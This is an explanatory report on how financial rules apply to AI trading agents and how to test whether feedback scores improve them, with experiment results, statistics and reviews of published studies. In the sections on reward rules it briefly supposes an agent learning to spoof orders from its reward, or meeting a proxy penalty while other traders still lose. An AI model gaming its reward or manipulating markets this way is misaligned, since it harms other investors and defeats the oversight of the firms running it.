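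Under RTS 6, which supplements the EU's main law on financial markets (MiFID II), firms must test algorithms away from live trading. Their methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended way, contribute to disorder or stop working properly in stressed markets. The testing rules don't cover a system that only makes decisions for people to carry out by hand. Once an algorithm is running, the firm must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and use an automated system to look for signs of market manipulation.

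The firm must assess its algorithms and controls every year and write a validation report. Its risk managers draw up the report, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests show whether the computers can handle heavy volume, but not what a learning agent would do in a crash. An agent that rewrites its instructions every week would go through 52 versions between reports, so the rule on approving substantial updates matters more for it than the yearly review.

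The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also applies its own rules on algorithmic trading, in MAR 7A of its handbook. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of firms' controls, which added no rules. The review covered 10 firms that trade with their own money, according to GRIP's *FCA shares findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls*. Most understood their obligations, but *FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes significant variation in how well they complied.

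A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* lists further upcoming changes to UK market rules, but none to RTS 6. The FCA's chief executive doubts that legislation can keep pace with AI. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes him as saying that "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore" in some areas, and that the FCA might act before legislation catches up.

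Breeden seems to have moved in the same direction. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is probably unrealistic to have a human check every action. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a possible shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. It also reported that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises on financial regulation, called for tighter safeguards on AI agents in June.

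### Retail agents and the firm-level rules

An order from a retail agent passes through much the same checks as one its owner types in. In the United States, the Market Access Rule applies to the broker that gives the order access to an exchange. But the rule covers the broker's controls and does not require the customer to test the agent, record changes to it or have a kill switch.

US rules for people who design trading algorithms leave a similar gap. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* refers to a requirement that people associated with a brokerage firm register if they help design or significantly modify an algorithmic trading strategy. The requirement does not cover language models or customers who rewrite an agent's strategy at home.

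RTS 6 also places its duties on firms. A firm that lets a client send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code must first assess the client's systems and controls, and must run the client's orders through controls that only the firm can change. These rules would cover an agent with that kind of access, but ordinary brokerage apps probably don't provide it, because the broker decides how to route the order.

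In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about brokerages that let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. They asked whether using a third-party agent reduces a broker's legal duties, what liability AI developers bear, and whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails such as funding limits, order-size limits, approval of trades and transaction logs. The letter describes disclaimers like Robinhood's but doesn't name the company. The lawmakers requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

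In May, Michael Selig, chair of the CFTC, which regulates futures, said the agency might introduce regulations on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated entities (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). He also thinks algorithms for trading or financial advice will need guardrails, according to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. Rules for exchanges and regulated firms might not cover someone who runs a home-made agent.

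### Rules about what an agent maximises

The Market Access Rule and RTS 6 regulate an agent's reward only through the behaviour that results. Neither specifies what an algorithm may maximise, how long a feedback window must be or how often a score may change an agent. If an agent learned to spoof from its reward, for example, the firm could breach RTS 6 because the agent behaved in an unintended way or because the firm's monitoring failed to catch the spoofing. Retraining an agent every night on one day's profit doesn't in itself break either rule.

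The US lawmakers Foster and Sherman urge the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive analytics, which it has since withdrawn. The proposal addressed whether a model's design favoured the firm over its customers. Foster and Sherman also ask whether agents "optimized toward similar objectives" could contribute to herding or market manipulation.

In her speech, Breeden goes further and asks whether agents' objective functions, the quantities they try to maximise, could include public policy goals. This would mean changing the reward itself. For example, a regulator could require the reward to include a penalty for selling into a rapidly falling market.

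Such a penalty would be another proxy, and as with Byrd's spoofing detector, an agent might satisfy it while other traders still lost heavily. Few firms would adopt the penalty voluntarily, because a firm would bear its full cost while much of the benefit would go to other investors. A regulator could read the reward formula but would have to test the trained agent to see whether the penalty had worked.

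Retail agents would be even harder to cover. Many have no reward formula for a regulator to inspect, and their objective may be a sentence the customer typed and can change at any time.

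## Evidence needed before trusting an agent's decisions

The controls in the previous section limit the harm an agent can do, but they don't show whether it should be given more money to trade. An owner who steers an agent by a score assumes that the agent trades well and that the score makes it trade better. Either assumption can be true without the other. A skilled agent might earn the same 8% a year without ever seeing a Sharpe ratio, and a useful score might improve an agent that still trades badly. A good trading record is no evidence that the score helped, because it doesn't show how the agent would have traded without one.

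### Testing whether the score helps

Comparing an agent's early and later results doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because conditions can change too. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which language models run a vending business, made this comparison after months of feedback. Daily growth in assets was lower on days 136 to 165 than on days 16 to 45 in 13 of 15 runs. *AutoVend* notes that conditions and inventories had changed in the meantime, so the comparison can't show whether the feedback helped or hurt. Likewise, if a trading agent's results improve between spring and autumn, the change in the market could be the reason.

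A better test is the one suggested earlier for Alpha Arena's visible ranking, with copies of the same agent trading on the same prices in three groups:

- **True score.** The agent receives its score as usual.
- **Random score.** The agent receives a number unrelated to its trading, in the same format and at the same times.
- **No score.** The agent receives no number, and nothing about it changes in response to results.

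The random score is necessary because a score usually comes with something else that might help by itself, such as the rewrite in ATLAS. To create random scores, the owner can shuffle real weekly scores from another run, which keeps their usual size and spread. The returns below are invented to show how to read the results.

| True score | Random score | No score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
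| 9% | 5% | 5% | The information in the score helps |
| 9% | 9% | 5% | Rewriting helps, but the score doesn't |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | Rewriting hurts, and the true score only makes up for it |

The same idea works for the other uses of a score. A program that allocates capital can give each agent's score to a different agent, and a training program can shuffle the rewards among its sampled answers.

When a test compares agents given their true score with agents given a random one, the second group must not be able to work out the true score. If those agents can see their balance and order history, the test measures only what the score adds to that information. The owner should also compare the two groups at equal risk, because a score that leads an agent to borrow more will raise its return in a rising market without improving its decisions.

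### How long the comparison takes

Suppose that the copies with the true score and the random score each have an annual volatility of 20%, and that their returns have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between them then has a volatility of

20% × √[2 × (1 − 0.95)] = 6.3%

If the true score really adds 5 percentage points a year, the expected t-statistic after y years is (5/6.3) × √y. It reaches 2 after 6.4 years, but half of such tests would still fall short of 2 at that point. It would take about 13 years for four out of five to reach it.

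| Correlation between the copies | Volatility of the difference | Years to an expected t of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3% | 128 |
| 0.8 | 12.6% | 26 |
| 0.95 | 6.3% | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.8% | 1.3 |

The top row roughly matches an owner running the agent for some years without a score and then for some years with one. Running both copies on the same prices removes most of the market's noise. The score is unlikely to be adding 5 points a year in the bottom row, however attractive that row looks, because two copies with a correlation of 0.99 make almost the same trades.

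Testing in several markets at once shortens the wait if the score's effects in those markets are independent. Ten such markets would cut 6.4 years to about eight months. But suppose the true score makes the agent more cautious. Its copies will then fall behind in every market during a worldwide rally, and ten markets will mostly repeat one result. If the differences in k markets have a correlation of c with one another, they are worth only

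k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

independent markets. With c = 0.3, ten markets are worth 2.7 and the test takes 2.4 years. A hundred are worth 3.3, and adding more can never bring the test below 1.9 years.

Repeated runs on the same prices reduce a different kind of noise. Wang found that two runs of the same model over the same period, usually about a year, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the results follow a bell curve, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so identical copies can easily differ by as much as the score is supposed to add. Averaging seven runs with the true score and seven with the random one would reduce this noise to about 2.5 points, enough for a 5-point gain to reach a t-statistic of 2. Those 14 runs would show whether the score helped in that year's market, but not whether it helps in other years.

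Wang has already used this design to test news instead of scores. Two models traded in three periods with real headlines, with none, and with headlines about the wrong company. Each comparison had 18 pairs of runs. Removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7), and swapping them changed it by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). A test of scores with the same number of runs could probably detect an effect of a little over 3 points in those three periods. In a backtest, however, the true score could appear to help only because it selects for wording that triggers the model's memory, and that advantage would disappear in live trading.

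### True, false and hidden feedback

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to this test. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether in a simulation. A separate risk program reduced or blocked orders that broke its limits. Some copies of each model received true reports of these interventions, rejected orders, slippage and account value. Others received false reports in the same format or no reports. The table gives total returns.

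| Model | True reports | False reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |
| Average | −22.8% | −27.4% | −28.5% |

True reports beat false ones by 4.6 points on average, but the standard error of that difference is 4.4 points. Even that standard error treats the five models as independent, though they all traded the same three assets in the same weeks. Each cell is a single run, so much of the variation could be the seed-to-seed variation that Wang found. A simple rule-based agent gained 1.5% over the same period, so the true reports didn't make these models good traders.

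The reports may have had a clearer effect on behaviour than on profit. Late in the test, the risk program altered the orders of four of the five models less when they received true reports than when they received false ones. Xue also points out that, with true reports, all five models' orders came closer to meeting the limits over the year. This is weaker evidence, because the models requested smaller positions as the year went on in all 15 runs, including those with false reports or none.

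Xue repeated the comparison with four models and 12 decisions in each of two market scares, the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank. True reports gave the best return in two of the eight pairings of model and scare. With three kinds of feedback, chance would produce about the same result.

These reports contained much more than a profit score, and the copies without reports could still see their portfolios, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a score. *AlphaPilot* (2026) reports a larger effect for another kind of feedback. Its language model searches for formulas that predict the returns of Chinese shares, and normally sees which formulas it has already tried and kept. Removing this record cut the total return from 48.6% to 26.4%. But this was also a single run, and no version received a false record. The drop is also unsurprising, since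 the model could no longer see which formulas it had already tried.

No published study appears to have compared true, random and absent profit scores over enough runs and markets to settle the question. Papadakis and colleagues could have come closer by adding a group with shuffled scores to their ATLAS experiment.

### From backtest to live money

No single test is enough to show that the agent trades well, so the owner can test it in stages that become more expensive and more realistic.

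| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Broken code, strategies that fail even on past data, bad behaviour in past crashes | Memory, overfitting |
| Paper trading | Knowledge of the future, tuning to the test period | Real costs, unfilled orders, luck |
| Small live account | Wrong assumptions about costs, faults in handling orders | The effect of large orders, rare losses, luck |

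Before paper trading starts, the owner should write down the version of the agent, the measure of success, the benchmark and the end date. Otherwise the owner may stop at a lucky moment. Someone who checks a worthless agent every week for a year, and stops as soon as its t-statistic passes 2, will declare success about 15% of the time. Someone who checks only once, at the end of the year, will do so about 2% of the time.

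If a score will steer the agent after launch, it also has to steer the agent during the test. If the agent's instructions stay fixed during the test but change in response to the score afterwards, the agent managing the money will be untested.

Even a small mistake about when news became available can make a losing trading rule look profitable in a backtest. Wang tested a rule that bought a company's shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly because it traded at the 4 p.m. close on headlines published that evening. When the backtest used each headline only after its publication and traded at the next open, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

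Wang also describes an automatic check for such leaks. It replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded decisions. Everything shown to the agent up to that day should stay exactly the same. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the agent made decisions on the chosen days.

A backtest can also cover a crash, which a live trial might not encounter for ten years. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June. They sold near the bottom and missed much of the recovery. The models' training data extended well past 2020, so any memory of the rebound should have helped them.

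Paper trading, which uses live prices and simulated money, rules out leakage. A backtest limited to the months after the model's training cut-off is nearly as good if nobody used those months to tune the agent.

The simulator still has to estimate which orders would have been filled and at what price. In Xue's five-year backtest of a rule-based agent, the total return fell from 96.5% with perfect execution to 13.6% once the simulator added fees, slippage, delays and rejected orders.

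An agent's owner can send the same orders to a small live account and a simulated one and compare the prices. Market movements largely cancel out because they affect both accounts. If the two prices for an order typically differ by 0.1%, a hundred orders are enough to measure the average gap to within about 0.01 percentage points, so the owner can learn the cost of small orders in weeks.

**A passive benchmark at equal risk.** At every stage, the owner needs to know what the same market exposure would have earned without the agent. Beta measures this exposure. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to move half as far as the market. In Wang's replay of 2022, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.4% on average, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%. Gemini's beta was 0.46, and an investor who had put 46% of their money in the fund and kept the rest in cash would have lost about 8.6%, before interest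 on the cash. Gemini did roughly as well as this mix, which needed no agent, so its ten-point lead over the fund is little evidence of skill.

### Judging decisions apart from profits

An agent can make a good decision and still lose money. *EvolveTrade* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own trading procedure, notes that a loss may come from poor research or an unavoidable shock, and a gain from sound analysis or luck. Its remedy is to store each result with the agent's stated reasons. This helps only if those reasons actually drove the decision, and earlier examples showed that they may not have.

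Comparing each decision with the alternatives available that day tests an agent without relying on its explanation. Wang replaced the stock in each of 9,101 buys and sells with random stocks from the same sector, keeping the date and direction. If the agents had no skill, their decisions would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average. They ranked at the 54th, and nearly as many runs fell in the bottom 5% as in the top 5%. The stocks they sold beat the S&P 500 fund by an average of 0.32 percentage points over the next five days.

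The owner can also ask the agent for probabilities and score them with the Brier rule, as in the Polymarket example earlier. For each forecast, the penalty is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent forecasts whether five stocks will beat the market next week.

| Stock | Stated probability | Beat the market? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
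| A | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| B | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| C | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| D | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| E | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.178, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The confident mistake about stock B accounts for more than half of the total penalty.

The rule rewards honesty. If the agent believes that an event has a probability of q but states p, the penalty it should expect is

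q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent can't change the last term, and the squared gap before it is smallest when p equals q. An agent that believes the probability is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says so, 0.25 if it plays safe with 50%, and 0.33 if it exaggerates to 90%. Other plausible rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, the same agent would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so it would do best by claiming certainty. The Brier rule also stops rewarding honesty if only the best forecaster in a contest wins a prize, because a forecaster then has a better chance of finishing first by exaggerating a few forecasts and getting lucky.

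Five forecasts are too few to show whether an agent has skill. If an agent can tell 55% chances from 45% ones, its expected Brier score is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. It would take about 1,600 independent forecasts for that difference to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Counting correct calls would reach the same threshold after about 400 forecasts, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was overconfident. Forecasts are easier to collect than trades, since the agent can make them every week for stocks it doesn't buy.

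As with the Bitcoin predictions, accuracy doesn't guarantee profitable trades. If a stock has a 60% chance of rising by 1% and a 40% chance of falling by 2%, an agent's forecast of a 60% chance of a rise is exactly right, but buying the stock loses 0.2% on average. On a prediction market, a correct forecast of 60% earns nothing on average if the contract costs 60 cents. The agent's Brier score has to beat that of the market's prices by enough to cover the fees.

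A language model may also write "80% confident" without being right 80% of the time. The review *The Alpha Illusion* lists this among the problems that would remain even if every backtest were clean. In a passage quoted by harbourfrontquant, it warns that "language confidence is not tradable probability". It recommends using language models to extract information from news and company filings, and separate programs to make forecasts, calibrate probabilities, size bets and handle orders. An owner could then test each part separately and find out which one was losing money.

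### How published studies measure up

*The Alpha Illusion* also proposes six minimum reporting rules and higher standards of evidence for stronger claims, so that a backtest can't pass as proof that an agent is ready for real money. Two other reviews suggest that the field is far from meeting these standards.

In the survey by Xia and colleagues, the papers on 48 of the 80 core systems reported how they dealt with companies that had failed or left the market, and the papers on 47 explained how orders became trades. Transaction costs were reported for only one of the 19 systems from the survey's search up to March 2026, compared with 46 of the 61 from a later search. Reporting seems to have improved recently, but it is unclear by how much, because the later search used only one database and the reviewers checked those papers less thoroughly.

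*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to 18 well-known studies. It covered six things: when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, what trading cost, how they chose the final version of the agent, and whether the test covered different market conditions. No study fully met the standard on any of the first five. On the sixth, only four studies showed separate results for at least two kinds of market according to the paper's text, or six according to one of its tables.

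The two reviews' findings on costs are compatible because Xia and colleagues counted papers that reported any cost, while Xu and colleagues wanted figures for commission and at least one other cost in every relevant experiment. Xu and colleagues picked their 18 studies to illustrate different designs, so the results aren't an estimate for the whole field. They judged what the papers reported, and researchers may have taken precautions they didn't mention.

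Some of their examples are still serious. FinMem chose the risk setting that had the highest return during the test. FinCon considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, a count nobody could have known when the test began. None of the 18 studies corrected its results for the number of versions tried. Of the ten with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

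Xu and colleagues also cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. The standard error is about 1, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

### Live benchmarks

Several research groups have tested agents on live markets to avoid leakage, including Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) with DeepFund, introduced in *Time Travel is Cheating*, and Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *AI-Trader*. Live testing solves the memory problem, but each day happens only once. Wang points out that nobody can repeat LiveTradeBench's 50-day test or run a newer model through it. Even if all 50 were trading days, an annual Sharpe ratio from such a test would have a standard error of about 2.2.

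In Agent Market Arena, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared different agent designs running on the same five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in live stock and cryptocurrency trading. They found that the agent's design affected results more than the choice of model. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that traded well in one agent will do as well with different instructions and tools. General knowledge of finance can't replace a trading test either, because *StockBench* (2025) found that models that excel at financial questions don't necessarily trade well.

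*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) Business School, describes a test in which agents built on ten families of models, including GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, traded currencies on live exchange rates. The school published the results in July 2026, according to its *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Currencies have no general upward trend like that of shares, so an agent trading them is less likely to look skilled merely because it held what everyone else held.

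The largest live record comes from a commercial system. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026 and called their language model 7.5 million times. As with Alpha Arena, the record is better evidence of the agents' habits than of their skill, because the agents all ran on the same model and traded the same 12 tokens during the same three weeks. The paper labels its findings as firm or provisional and has retracted three earlier results. A second trial, from June to August, used mostly simulated money.

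The essay *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, written for investment professionals, describes the public results so far as "indistinguishable from random". It also argues against reading too much into those results, because most of the public experiments are by outsiders, and some involve little more than asking ChatGPT what to buy. A fund with an agent that worked would earn more by trading with it than by publishing the results.
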